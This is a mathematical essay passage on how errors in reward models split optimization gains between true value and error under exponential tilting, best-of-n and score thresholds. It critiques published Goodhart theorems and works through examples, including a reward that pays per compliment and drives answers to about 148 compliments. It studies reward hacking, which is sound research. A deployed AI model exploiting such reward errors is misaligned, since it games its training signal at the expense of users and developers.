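R² differs from ρ². For Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 0.25, R² is 0.75 and ρ² is 0.8. For Var(X) = 4, R² is −3 and ρ² is 0.2. A predictor fitted by least squares over the base policy's outputs never has a negative R², because predicting the mean would do better. For a reward whose error is independent of true value, R² has no lower bound. Whenever Var(X) exceeds Var(V), or equivalently whenever the real share is below one half, the optimized policy is further from the ideal policy than the base policy was. With Var(X) = 4 and β = 0.5, training increases the policy's distance from the ideal from 2 nats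 to 8 nats, even though it raises true value by 2, as much as the ideal policy does.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on why the developers penalize KL divergence. Suppose moving away from the base policy reduces fluency or variety, which V leaves out, and β is how much the developers mind each nat of divergence. Then they care about E[V] − β · KL. Relative to the base policy, the ideal policy scores 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the policy trained on the noisy reward scores 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, which is worse than the 0 they would get by not training at all. If the penalty is there only to limit the damage from reward errors, the drift in X is harmless as long as the error is independent of everything they value.

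Developers who value each nat at β and know the real share, ρ², can avoid the loss by optimizing less. For any method that selects on U alone, the true gain is ρ² times the proxy gain, so the objective they care about is ρ²E[U] − β · KL, apart from a constant. Dividing it by ρ² shows that the optimum is the ordinary tilted policy with β/ρ² in place of β. With Var(X) = 4, this raises β from 0.5 to 2.5. The true gain falls from 2 to 0.4, but the divergence falls from 10 nats to 0.4, and the score rises from −3 to 0.2. With Var(X) = 0.25, β rises only to 0.625, and the score only from 0.75 to 0.8.

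### The same fraction in older fields

Raising β in this way amounts to replacing each score with the expected true value given the score. Educational testers have done something similar for decades. In classical test theory, a student's observed score is a true score plus an uncorrelated error, and the reliability of the test is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, takes the following estimate from a 1947 textbook by Kelley:

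estimated true score = (1 − ρ²) × average score + ρ² × observed score,

where ρ² is the reliability. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* derives both quantities together, ρ as the correlation of observed with true scores and ρ² as the slope for predicting one from the other.

Brennan objects that a student has a separate estimated score for each group they belong to, since each group has its own average. The objection also applies to reward models. In tilting, the relevant group consists of the outputs that the base policy would produce for a single prompt. A reward model may be very reliable over outputs pooled from many prompts, because its scores separate easy prompts from hard ones, and still have a low real share within each prompt, where the optimization takes place.

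Animal breeders use the fraction to predict how much selection will improve a trait. A breeder may select the sheep with the heaviest fleeces, but their offspring inherit only part of that superiority. Lohmann Information's *Jay Lush* quotes the rule from the 1945 edition of Lush's *Animal Breeding Plans*, which says that the expected improvement is the selected parents' superiority multiplied by the fraction of total variance that is additive genetic variance. Lush called this fraction heritability, and later geneticists named the rule the breeder's equation. Here U is the measured trait, V is the part that parents pass on, and X is everything else. Litter size in pigs has a heritability of about 0.10, so about a tenth of the parents' advantage appears in the next generation.

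Breeders' formula for the gain from selection also includes a factor like ρ. *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* gives the gain as i · h · σ_G, where the selection intensity i is the superiority of the selected parents in standard deviations of the measured trait, h is the square root of heritability and σ_G is the genetic standard deviation. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* has the same formula for selection on an index of several traits, with the correlation between index and genetic merit in place of h. For a tilted Gaussian, i corresponds to √(2 KL), and the formula becomes ρσ_V√(2 KL), the true gain at a fixed KL divergence. The analogy weakens over repeated rounds because selecting parents narrows the genetic variation among them, which slows later progress, whereas tilting a Gaussian leaves its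 variance unchanged.

In decision analysis, *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average. With independent Gaussian errors and options of equal true value, this average shortfall, or disappointment, is 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options and 1.54 for ten. The real share of the apparent gain is zero in both cases because the options are equally good. If the three options' true values lie one standard deviation apart, the shortfall drops to 0.22.

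Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that average disappointment, the estimate minus the true value of the chosen option, can't be negative for any distribution of zero-mean errors. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate. On average, the best option's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. The theorem concerns only the gap between estimate and value, so it doesn't imply that selection lowers the true value.

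Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, in which the analyst combines each estimate with a prior estimate of the option's value and chooses the option with the highest result. With Gaussian priors and errors, the weight on the estimate is the variance ratio again. If every option has the same prior and the same error variance, the correction doesn't affect the ranking and changes only how much improvement the analyst should expect. Ben-Haim questions where the analyst would get the prior.

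The share of a proxy gain that is real can be estimated from the spread of the results. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for automatically improving language model prompts, does this for its own reported gains. The true effects of the candidate changes had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88%, while the typical measurement had a standard error of 3.05%. Based on the ratio of true variance to total variance, about 28% of a typical change's measured advantage over the average change was real. Testing each prompt on more examples would raise that share, because the error there is sampling noise. Scoring a text again with the same reward model doesn't help, because the model's error on that text is fixed.

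## Errors that are not Gaussian but still lighter than exponential

When value and error are independent and Gaussian, the real share is the same at every tilt strength. For other independent errors with tails lighter than exponential, optimizing harder still raises true value, but the real share usually changes as the tilt gets stronger and may tend to one or zero.

### True value rises for any independent error

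Let V and X be independent under the base policy, and suppose that their cumulant generating functions, K_V(λ) and K_X(λ), are finite. For any function f of the true value, the mean of f(V) after tilting is

E[f(V) exp(λ(V + X))] / E[exp(λ(V + X))].

Independence splits each expectation into a factor from V and a factor from X:

(E[f(V) exp(λV)] · E[exp(λX)]) / (E[exp(λV)] · E[exp(λX)]).

The factor E[exp(λX)] cancels, so the tilted distribution of V is the same as a perfect reward would produce at the same β, whatever the distribution of the error. Its mean is K_V′(λ), which never decreases as λ grows.

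How far does it rise? Let M be the upper limit of V, meaning the smallest number that V never exceeds, or infinity if there is none. Choose two numbers c < d below M. Before renormalization, tilting by V multiplies the probability of outputs with V ≤ c by at most exp(λc), and that of outputs with V > d by at least exp(λd). Writing P_λ for probabilities after tilting,

P_λ(V ≤ c) / P_λ(V > d) ≤ exp(−λ(d − c)) · P(V ≤ c) / P(V > d).

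The right side goes to zero, so the total probability of outputs with V ≤ c does too. *Limit Laws for Exponential Families*, by Balkema, Klüppelberg and Resnick, uses the same comparison to show that tilting concentrates a distribution at its upper limit.

The mean of V among outputs with V ≤ c is a tilted mean, so it never falls as λ grows. Since these outputs also become vanishingly rare, the overall mean is at least c in the limit. This holds for every c below M, so the mean tends to M.

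The argument requires that V and X are independent under the base policy, that K_V(λ) and K_X(λ) are finite for every positive λ, and that V has a finite mean. Under these conditions, true value rises to its upper limit as β goes to zero, or grows without bound if V has no upper limit.

Only the upper tails of V and X matter for the second condition. Suppose a reward model occasionally gives an answer a very low score, regardless of its quality. The error then has a long and possibly heavy lower tail, but exp(λX) is close to zero there, so K_X(λ) stays finite.

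### The published theorem

The result is close to Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, who assume that X and V are light-tailed, V is unbounded and U has a continuous distribution. They conclude that the mean of V under the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The theorem's statement omits independence, but the heading above it includes the condition, and they later confirm that the theorem requires it.

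Their printed proof does not establish the conclusion. They take the median c of the proxy reward under the optimal policy and split the mean of V there. Outputs above the median have at least the average true value, so

E[V] ≥ ½ E[V | U < c] + ½ E[V],

with all means under the optimal policy. They then let β go to zero and give the last term the value infinity. But that term is half of the quantity that they want to prove infinite. Without this step, the inequality shows only that outputs below the median have, on average, no more true value than outputs in general.

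The hypothesis is also too broad, because the paper's definition of light tails includes exponential tails, for which no optimum exists at small β. If V is standard normal and X is exponential with rate 1, an optimal policy exists only for β above 1, and its true gain, 1/β, is always below 1. Requiring K_V(λ) and K_X(λ) to be finite for every positive λ removes this problem, and the theorem then follows from the factorization even if U is not continuous. When optimization instead keeps only outputs above a score threshold, the paper does require an error tail lighter than every exponential.

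### How the real share depends on the tilt strength

The error factor cancels from the distribution of V, and the value factor cancels from the distribution of X in the same way. So

true gain = K_V′(λ) − K_V′(0),

error gain = K_X′(λ) − K_X′(0),

and the real share is the true gain divided by the sum of the two. For a weak tilt, each gain is about λ times a variance, which gives the familiar ratio Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). As λ grows, the variances themselves change. If developers raise λ slightly, the fraction of the additional proxy gain that is real is

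K_V″(λ) / (K_V″(λ) + K_X″(λ)).

This marginal share is the same variance ratio, measured among the current policy's outputs instead of the base policy's. It falls if tilting spreads the errors out and rises if tilting squeezes them together.

The KL divergence also splits into a part for V and a part for X. The part for X, the error, is λK_X′(λ) − K_X(λ), which equals the KL divergence from the tilted policy to the ideal policy that developers would get by tilting with V alone. For errors that spread out, this part can make up nearly all of the divergence.

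### Growth rates by tail shape

Densities proportional to exp(−|x|^k/k) with k above 1 have tails lighter than exponential. The standard Gaussian has k = 2. A larger k gives a thinner tail, and the tail approaches an exponential one as k falls towards 1. Zhang and colleagues grade tails by an exponent θ, which equals k for these densities.

Tilting adds λx to the exponent of the density, which for positive x becomes

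λx − x^k/k.

This is largest where its derivative, λ − x^(k−1), is zero, so the tilted density peaks at

x = λ^(1/(k−1)).

For large λ, nearly all the tilted probability lies within a distance of the peak that is small compared with the peak's distance from zero, and the mean grows at the same rate as the peak. Biret, Broniatowski and Cao (2013) prove this in *A Sharp Abelian Theorem for the Laplace Transform* for a wide class of densities exp(−g(x)) in which g is convex, grows faster than any straight line and meets some smoothness conditions. The peak is the point x̂ where g′(x̂) = λ, and the tilted mean and variance are asymptotically x̂ and 1/g″(x̂).

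The same approximation gives the KL divergence, λK′(λ) − K(λ). K(λ) is close to the peak value of the exponent, λx̂ − g(x̂), so the divergence is close to g(x̂), which is roughly minus the logarithm of the base density at the new mean. The maximum of λx − g(x) over x, as a function of λ, is called the convex conjugate of g. Balkema, Klüppelberg and Stadtmüller, in *Tauberian Results for Densities with Gaussian Tails*, study this correspondence between a density's tail and its moment generating function, exp(K(λ)), in both directions.

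The table gives the leading terms for large λ. The density in the last row is an example from Biret and colleagues, and *Light tails* (2013) gives the same rates for its mean and variance.

| Base distribution | Tilted mean | Tilted variance | KL divergence | Gain for a given KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 1 | e^λ | e^λ | λe^λ | KL / log KL |
| k = 1.5 | λ² | 2λ | 2λ³/3 | (1.5 KL)^(2/3) |
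| k = 2 (Gaussian) | λ | 1 | λ²/2 | (2 KL)^(1/2) |
| k = 4 | λ^(1/3) | λ^(−2/3)/3 | λ^(4/3)/4 | (4 KL)^(1/4) |
| exp(−e^(x−1)) for x ≥ 0, up to a constant | log λ | 1/λ | λ | log KL |

Let V be standard normal, so the true gain is λ. If the error has k = 4, its gain is only about λ^(1/3), and the real share tends to one. If the error has k = 1.5, its gain is about λ², and the real share is about 1/(1 + λ), which tends to zero. The next table compares both cases with a standard normal error. I computed the entries from the tilted densities, not from the leading terms.

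| | Error with k = 4 | Error with k = 2 | Error with k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real share for a weak tilt | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| β = 0.5: true gain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| β = 0.5: error gain | 1.04 | 2 | 4.27 |
| β = 0.5: real share | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5: KL divergence (nats) | 2.9 | 4 | 7.1 |
| β = 0.125: true gain | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| β = 0.125: error gain | 1.96 | 8 | 64.1 |
| β = 0.125: real share | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
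| β = 0.125: KL divergence (nats) | 37 | 64 | 372 |

The three errors have similar variances, and histograms of a few hundred samples would look much alike. Yet at β = 0.125 the real share ranges from 0.11 to 0.80. The shares already differ at β = 0.5, a more moderate tilt, but by much less.

At a fixed β the error's shape makes no difference to the true gain, but at a fixed KL divergence it does. With k = 1.5, the error accounts for almost all of the divergence, about 2λ³/3 nats. Solving for λ gives

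true gain ≈ (1.5 KL)^(1/3).

For k = 1.5, true value still grows without limit, but as the cube root of the KL divergence instead of the square root. At 372 nats the true gain is 8, compared with 27.3 for a perfect reward. For any k between 1 and 2, the true gain grows like KL^(1 − 1/k), and the exponent falls to zero as the error's tail approaches an exponential. For k above 2, the error's share of the divergence becomes negligible, and the true gain approaches √(2 KL), as with a perfect reward.

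The proxy reward behaves in the opposite way. With k = 1.5 it grows like KL^(2/3), faster than the √KL upper bound that Mroueh proved for sub-Gaussian rewards. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would prefer the k = 1.5 error to the k = 4 error, although it yields far less true reward per nat of divergence. If instead V has k = 1.5 and the error is Gaussian, the true gain grows like KL^(2/3) and the real share tends to one. Within this family, whichever of V and X has the heavier upper tail eventually accounts for nearly all of the proxy gain.

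If V and X have the same k but different widths, the share tends to a limit strictly between zero and one. Suppose the error has the same shape as the value but is twice as wide. For a weak tilt the share is 1/5, whatever the value of k. Under strong tilting it tends to

1 / (1 + 2^(k/(k−1))),

which is 0.28 for k = 4 and 0.11 for k = 1.5. Only k = 2 keeps it at 0.2 throughout.

### A Poisson error

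Suppose a reward model adds one point for each compliment to the user in an answer. Under the base policy, the number of compliments is Poisson with mean 1 and independent of the answer's true value, which is standard normal. Value and error have equal variance, so for a weak tilt, half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value.

Tilting a Poisson variable with mean 1 gives a Poisson variable with mean e^λ. At β = 1, the true gain is 1 and the error gain is 1.7, at a cost of 1.5 nats. At β = 0.2, or λ = 5, the numbers are

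true gain = 5,

error gain = e⁵ − 1 ≈ 147,

KL divergence = 12.5 + (5e⁵ − e⁵ + 1) ≈ 12.5 + 594.7 ≈ 607 nats.

The average answer now contains about 148 compliments, and only 3% of the proxy gain is real. Of the next small increase in proxy reward, only 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%, would be real. Raising the true gain from 5 to 6 would take roughly another 1,400 nats. In general, the true gain grows about as fast as the logarithm of the KL divergence.

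This example meets all the conditions for success: the error is independent of true value, its tail is super-exponentially light, and true value grows without limit as β goes to zero. At β = 0.2, the answers are five standard deviations better than before if V measures everything that matters. If users dislike reading 148 compliments, then either V omits something that matters or the error is not independent of what the developers want.

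### Errors and values with an upper limit

If the error has a maximum, the error gain can't exceed that maximum minus the mean error. When V has no upper limit, the true gain keeps growing, so the real share tends to one.

For example, let V be standard normal and let X be uniform between −1.5 and 1.5. The real share starts at 0.57 for a weak tilt. At λ = 5, the true gain is 5 and the error gain is 1.3, so the real share is 0.79. The error accounts for 1.7 nats of the KL divergence and the value for 12.5. For large λ, the error's part grows like log λ, because the policy concentrates the errors in an ever narrower band just below 1.5.

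When the true value V has no upper limit, clipping the proxy reward U at a maximum makes the error depend on V, so the factorization argument fails. Every output whose true value is above the cap must have a negative error. As β goes to zero, the policy approaches choosing among the outputs at the cap in their base proportions, so the true value it achieves levels off. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic failures they describe, but warn that clipping can itself make a reward wrong. For example, clipping a stock-trading agent's reward would remove its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

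True value also levels off if V has an upper limit. Suppose V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the base policy is correct 10% of the time, and the error is standard normal. The true gain can't exceed 0.9, while the error gain equals λ, which has no limit.

| λ | True gain | Error gain | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.09λ | λ | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 3 | 0.16 |
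| 5 | 0.84 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.08 |

The real share first rises, because the variance of V grows as the fraction of correct answers approaches one half. It later falls towards zero, because almost every answer is already correct and further tilting can only raise the error. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 adds less than 0.06 to the true gain but more than 37 nats to the KL divergence. Under exponential tilting, an independent error can make true value plateau but never decline.

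When both V and X have upper limits, the gain in each tends to its headroom, the distance from its base mean to its maximum, as the tilt grows stronger. The real share tends to V's headroom divided by the total headroom. With the binary V above and the uniform error, the headrooms are 0.9 and 1.5, so the share rises from 0.11 for a weak tilt to 0.375 in the limit. This case includes language models that write texts of limited length. Independence is a strong assumption there, because it requires some texts to combine the highest possible true value with the highest possible error, and the policy concentrates on those texts.

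### When a strongly tilted density becomes Gaussian

Many light-tailed densities look increasingly Gaussian as the tilt gets stronger, even if the base density does not. Balkema, Klüppelberg and Resnick (1993), in *Densities with Gaussian Tails*, give conditions under which this happens. They consider densities whose upper tail behaves like

γ(x) exp(−g(x)),

where g is smooth and strictly convex and γ is nearly constant in a sense that depends on g.

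Let x̂ again be the point where g′(x̂) = λ, and let s = 1/√g″(x̂). Measure distance from the peak in units of s by writing x = x̂ + su. A second-order expansion of g gives

λx − g(x) ≈ λx̂ − g(x̂) − u²/2.

The terms linear in u cancel because g′(x̂) = λ, and the coefficient of u² is one half because s² g″(x̂) = 1. This leaves the exponent of a standard Gaussian in u. The approximation works if g″ is nearly constant within several multiples of s around x̂.

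The 1993 paper makes this precise by treating s(x) = 1/√g″(x) as a function of x and requiring it to be self-neglecting. This means that for every fixed u, the ratio

s(x + u·s(x)) / s(x)

tends to 1 as x approaches the upper end of the distribution, uniformly over bounded ranges of u. The function γ must satisfy the same condition, with steps of the same size. Under these conditions, and if the base density is bounded, the tilted density converges to a Gaussian after centring at x̂ and scaling by s. Its tails also come under control, so the mean and variance converge along with the shape, and s² can be replaced by the actual tilted variance, K″(λ).

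All densities exp(−|x|^k/k) with k above 1 meet the condition. For k = 1.5 and λ = 8, the tilted density peaks at 64 and s is 4. Moving one s to the right changes g″ by only about 3%, so the tilted density is close to a Gaussian with variance 16, and its skewness is about 0.03. More generally, *Light tails* shows that the skewness vanishes in the limit for the densities that Biret and colleagues study. An exponential density fails the condition because it stays exponential at every tilt strength for which an optimum exists.

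If V and X both satisfy the conditions, the formulas for Gaussian rewards apply locally, with K_V″(λ) and K_X″(λ) in place of the base variances. Developers at tilt strength λ can treat the current policy as a new Gaussian base policy, as long as further tilting moves V and X by no more than a few of their current standard deviations. Within that range, the marginal share stays nearly constant. This share is also the approximate slope of the line that predicts true value from proxy reward among the current outputs. With a standard normal V and an error with k = 1.5, the slope at λ = 8 is about 1/17, although true value's share of the total gain in proxy reward up to that point is 0.11.

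Balkema and colleagues also describe how a very large sum divides among its independent parts. Given a high proxy reward u, the true value is approximately Gaussian around the point v where

g_V′(v) = g_X′(u − v),

with g_V and g_X the exponents for value and error. At that point, trading a little value for a little error would leave the joint density unchanged to first order. For two Gaussians the equation gives the regression line. With the k = 1.5 error it becomes v = √(u − v), so an output with a proxy reward of 72 typically has a true value of about 8 and an error of about 64.

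A super-exponentially light tail does not guarantee a Gaussian limit. *Limit Laws for Exponential Families* proves that if a distribution, after centring and scaling, converges to some shape as the tilting grows stronger, that shape must be a normal or a gamma distribution, possibly reversed. The uniform error gives a reversed gamma, because its distance below the maximum becomes exponential with mean 1/λ.

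For other error distributions, the tilted distribution never approaches a Gaussian as λ grows. Suppose the error takes the values j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with probabilities proportional to exp(−j³). At λ = 13, more than 99% of the outputs have an error of exactly 2. At λ = 19, errors of 2 and 3 are equally common, and soon afterwards nearly every output has an error of 3, so the mean error climbs in steps. With a standard normal V, the marginal share is about 0.995 at λ = 13 and 0.8 at λ = 19. A Poisson error also takes only whole-number values, but its tilted distribution approaches a Gaussian because its spread grows with λ until the gaps between values are negligible in comparison.

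The paper's most extreme example is a single light-tailed distribution that, when tilted, centred and scaled, comes arbitrarily close to every possible shape at some sequence of increasing tilt strengths. The formula for the marginal share still holds for such an error, because it requires only the two variances at the current λ. But without some regularity in the tail, those variances can't be used to predict the effect of a stronger tilt.

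## Best-of-n and score thresholds instead of tilting

Exponential tilting gives the highest proxy reward for a given KL divergence, but developers often use simpler methods. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n outputs from the base policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. With a score threshold, they discard every output whose proxy reward is below some level t. Kwa and colleagues suggest the threshold as a model of an agent that picks at random from all acceptable actions.

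Best-of-n and score thresholds both select on the proxy reward U alone, so when value and error are independent Gaussians, the true gain is still ρ² times the proxy gain. Both methods get less proxy gain per nat of KL divergence than tilting. With other error distributions, optimizing harder can also lower true value for a while.

### The cost of each method in nats

A threshold multiplies the probability of every surviving output by 1/P(U > t), with the probability under the base policy. The log-ratio is the same for all surviving outputs, so

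KL = −log P(U > t).

For best-of-n, suppose that no two draws ever have the same score, and let F(u) be the probability that a base output scores at most u. An output with score u wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability F(u)^(n−1), and it can be any of the n draws. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its probability by

n F(u)^(n−1).

The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log F(U) over the winners. For a single draw, F(U) is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner it is the largest of n such numbers, which is below q with probability q^n. So −log F(U) exceeds s with probability exp(−ns), which makes it an exponential variable with mean 1/n. Hence

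KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Many papers treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound when the set of outputs is finite. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1. As n grows, best-of-n approaches always returning the better output, so its KL divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

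The formula overstates the KL divergence when the same output is likely to appear more than once among the n draws. If no output has probability above δ, the excess is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, which is negligible for long texts but not for one-word answers. Mroueh proves that the formula is exact if there are infinitely many outputs, each with its own reward, and the reward's distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing.

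### Gaussian rewards

The table compares the proxy gains for a Gaussian reward, in units of its standard deviation σ.

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Gain | Gain from tilting at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| Best of 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| Best of 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |
| Threshold 1σ above the mean | 1.84 | 1.53 | 1.92 |
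| Threshold 2σ above the mean | 3.78 | 2.37 | 2.75 |
| Threshold 3σ above the mean | 6.61 | 3.28 | 3.64 |

At equal KL divergence, best-of-1,000 achieves 94% of the gain from tilting, and the 3σ threshold achieves 90%. In the running example with Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 4, best-of-1,000 raises true value by 1.45, compared with 1.54 for tilting. So for Gaussian rewards, the gain in true value depends little on the exponential form of the tilt.

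A threshold does worst because it gives all surviving outputs the same multiplier. With a 3σ threshold, an output at 5σ is weighted no more than one at 3.01σ, while one at 2.99σ is excluded. Best-of-n's multiplier rises more smoothly with score, though it never exceeds n. Best-of-2,000 gains about 3.44σ at 6.60 nats, almost the same KL divergence as the 3σ threshold.

Any policy π scores β · KL(π ‖ πλ) lower than the tilted policy πλ on the penalized objective. If both have the same divergence from the base policy, their penalties are equal and the whole shortfall is in the mean reward. Dividing the shortfalls in the table by β therefore gives a KL(π ‖ πλ) of 0.67 nats for best-of-1,000 and 1.28 nats for the 3σ threshold.

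Zhang and colleagues describe best-of-n as asymptotically close to the KL-constrained optimum when rewards are bounded and some regularity assumptions hold. For Gaussian rewards, the distance between the two instead rises from 0.49 nats at n = 100 to 0.81 at n = 10,000, because best-of-n scores bunch together as n grows while a tilted Gaussian keeps its spread. Even so, the ratio of their reward gains tends to one.

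Mroueh bounds the distance between the best-of-n and tilted policies for rewards between −M and M, with n = exp(D) for a KL limit of D nats. The bound is proportional to λ(exp(2Mλ) − 1) exp(−D/2). But tilting such a reward reaches D nats only if 2Mλ is at least D, so the bound grows with D and can't show that the two policies converge.

In practice, the number of samples limits best-of-n long before the KL divergence does. The gain from best-of-n grows roughly like σ√(2 log n), so doubling the gain of best-of-1,000 would take more than ten billion samples.

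### Unlimited true value above a threshold

For errors that aren't Gaussian, Kwa and colleagues prove a counterpart to the result for tilting. Their Theorem 6 assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | U > t] grows without limit as the threshold t rises.

The proof compares outputs with V < c and outputs with V > c + 1, for any level c. An output with true value v passes the threshold with probability P(X > t − v), which is larger for larger v. So

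P(V < c | U > t) / P(V > c + 1 | U > t) ≤ [P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

The first factor on the right tends to zero by assumption, and the second doesn't depend on t, so low-value outputs become vanishingly rare among those that pass the threshold. The threshold also favours the better ones among them, so their mean value is at least E[V | V < c], and they can't pull the overall mean down by being extremely bad. The overall mean therefore exceeds c for large enough t, and since c was arbitrary, it grows without bound.

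An exponential error narrowly fails the condition, because with rate r the ratio is always exp(−r). In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out the case where V is uniform between 0 and 1. For any threshold above 1, the probability that a sample with true value v passes is proportional to exp(rv), so the true values of the samples that pass have the same distribution as tilting by V with strength r would give. With r = 5, their mean is 0.81, and raising the threshold further doesn't change it.

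The condition implies a super-exponentially light tail, but the converse fails. According to Kwa and colleagues, the condition also rules out large jumps in the decay of the tail. Suppose the error takes only the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities proportional to exp(−x^1.5), and the true value V is standard normal. At a threshold of 100, nearly all outputs that pass have an error of 64 and a true value just above 36. At a threshold of 120, an output with an error of 64 would need a true value above 56, which is far less likely than an error of 128. Nearly all outputs that pass therefore have an error of 128, and their mean true value is about zero.

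The same collapse happens before every later doubling, so true value doesn't converge as the threshold rises. Tilting the same distribution gives a true gain of exactly λ at every tilt strength. Such outputs are far too improbable for anyone to sample, but the example proves that tails lighter than any exponential, which are enough for tilting, are not enough on their own for thresholds.

By contrast, for the smooth, regular tails considered earlier, thresholds and tilts split the proxy reward between V and X in nearly the same way.

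### From thresholds to best-of-n

Theorem 6 is about thresholds, but it extends to best-of-n. If the second-highest score among n draws is s, the top-scoring draw has the same distribution as a base output conditioned on scoring above s. Best-of-n is therefore a threshold method whose threshold is the second-highest score. As n grows, that score rises without limit, and so does the mean true value of the top-scoring draw.

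This argument also needs a lower bound on true value when the runner-up scores low. Independence provides one because higher true values are always more likely to pass a threshold, so E[V | U > t] is never below the base mean. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, likewise notes that unlimited losses of true value can't occur under its assumptions, which include independence.

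Kwa and colleagues tested best-of-n in a simulation with independent true value V and error X. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and X a standard deviation of 1, raised n from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials. With normal error, true value rose steadily throughout. With heavy-tailed error, either lognormal or Student-t, true value rose at first and then started to fall. In five of six combinations, the fall started at an n of around 100 to 1,000.

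If V is also normal, the Gaussian formulas predict a mean true value of about 7.7 at n = 65,536, 3.8 standard deviations above the base mean. The design was favourable because the error was independent of the value by construction and had only a quarter of its variance.

### Correlation among the selected outputs

Developers might check their reward model by measuring the correlation between U and V among the outputs they have selected. If V and X are Gaussian, that correlation depends on the selection method.

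True value scatters around a straight line in the proxy reward, with slope ρ², and the scatter is independent of U. A threshold changes neither the slope nor the scatter, but it narrows the range of U. Measure t from the mean of U. Above a high threshold, scores bunch just over t with a standard deviation of about σ_U²/t. The scatter then dominates, and the correlation is approximately

(σ_V/σ_X) · (σ_U/t),

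which tends to zero. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the result in terms of the fraction α of outputs that pass the threshold. To leading order, t/σ_U is √(2 log(1/α)), so the correlation falls very slowly as selection becomes stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend the result to Gaussian errors correlated with V in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

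When V and X have equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 under the base policy. It falls to 0.52 among outputs that score above the mean, 0.26 above 3σ_U and 0.21 above 4σ_U, a threshold that only about one output in 30,000 passes. Among outputs selected by best-of-1,000, it is about 0.33. Tilting shifts both Gaussians without changing their variances, so the correlation stays at 0.71 however strong the tilt.

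El-Mhamdi and Hoang count a vanishing correlation as a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal. In the Gaussian case, however, the mean true value above a threshold t keeps growing in proportion to t, so further optimization still helps. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore track the mean as well as the correlation, and call a vanishing correlation with a growing mean "benign". Their result for the mean assumes that V has a larger variance than X, but this assumption isn't needed when the errors are independent.

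The slope of true value on proxy reward is a better guide to whether the reward model still works than the correlation among selected outputs, because selection on U leaves the slope unchanged. Developers who looked only at the correlation might wrongly conclude that the reward model had stopped working.

### When a higher threshold lowers true value

If V and X are independent, stronger tilting never lowers true value. Thresholds have no such guarantee, even for errors with very light tails.

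Suppose a reward model adds ten points to the 1% of answers that contain a certain phrase, regardless of their quality. The rest of the error is standard normal, and so is V. The next table gives the true gain from a threshold and from tilting at the same KL divergence.

| Threshold on U | KL divergence (nats) | True gain from threshold | True gain from tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
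| 2.5 | 3.03 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 4.59 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 7.15 | 1.32 | 1.59 |

At a threshold of 5, about 98% of the surviving answers contain the phrase, and almost any answer with the phrase passes, whatever its quality. Above 10, answers with the phrase must also be good to pass, so true value rises again. The error satisfies the condition of Theorem 6, which guarantees that true value grows in the limit but allows it to fall before then.

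At the two lower thresholds, thresholding yields about twice as much true value as tilting. Tilting multiplies the odds of answers with the phrase by exp(10λ), while a threshold gives them no more weight than any other answer that passes. Tilting gets the most proxy reward per nat, but it doesn't always get the most true value per nat.

*Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) builds on a theorem by Lagziel and Lehrer to show that raising the threshold can lower the mean true value, for any bounded true value V. In its construction, V lies between 0 and 1, and the error is exactly 2 with probability one third and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. If V is uniform, its mean is 0.5 under the base policy and 0.58 among outputs with U of at least 1. At a threshold of 2, the outputs that pass almost surely have an error of 2, so the mean returns to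 0.5. Heinsalu suggests that a journal editor with noisy referee reports could sometimes publish better papers by lowering the acceptance threshold.

Such reversals cannot occur if the error has a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm is a concave function. Saumard and Wellner (2017), in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²*, attribute the basic theorem to Bradley Efron, who proved in 1965 that if V and X are independent and log-concave, the mean of any increasing function of V given V + X never falls as V + X rises. They note that this conclusion about V holds even if only X is log-concave.

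The reason is short. Given U = u, the density of V is proportional to p(v)q(u − v), where p and q are the base densities of V and X. Raising the score from u to u′ multiplies this density by

q(u′ − v) / q(u − v).

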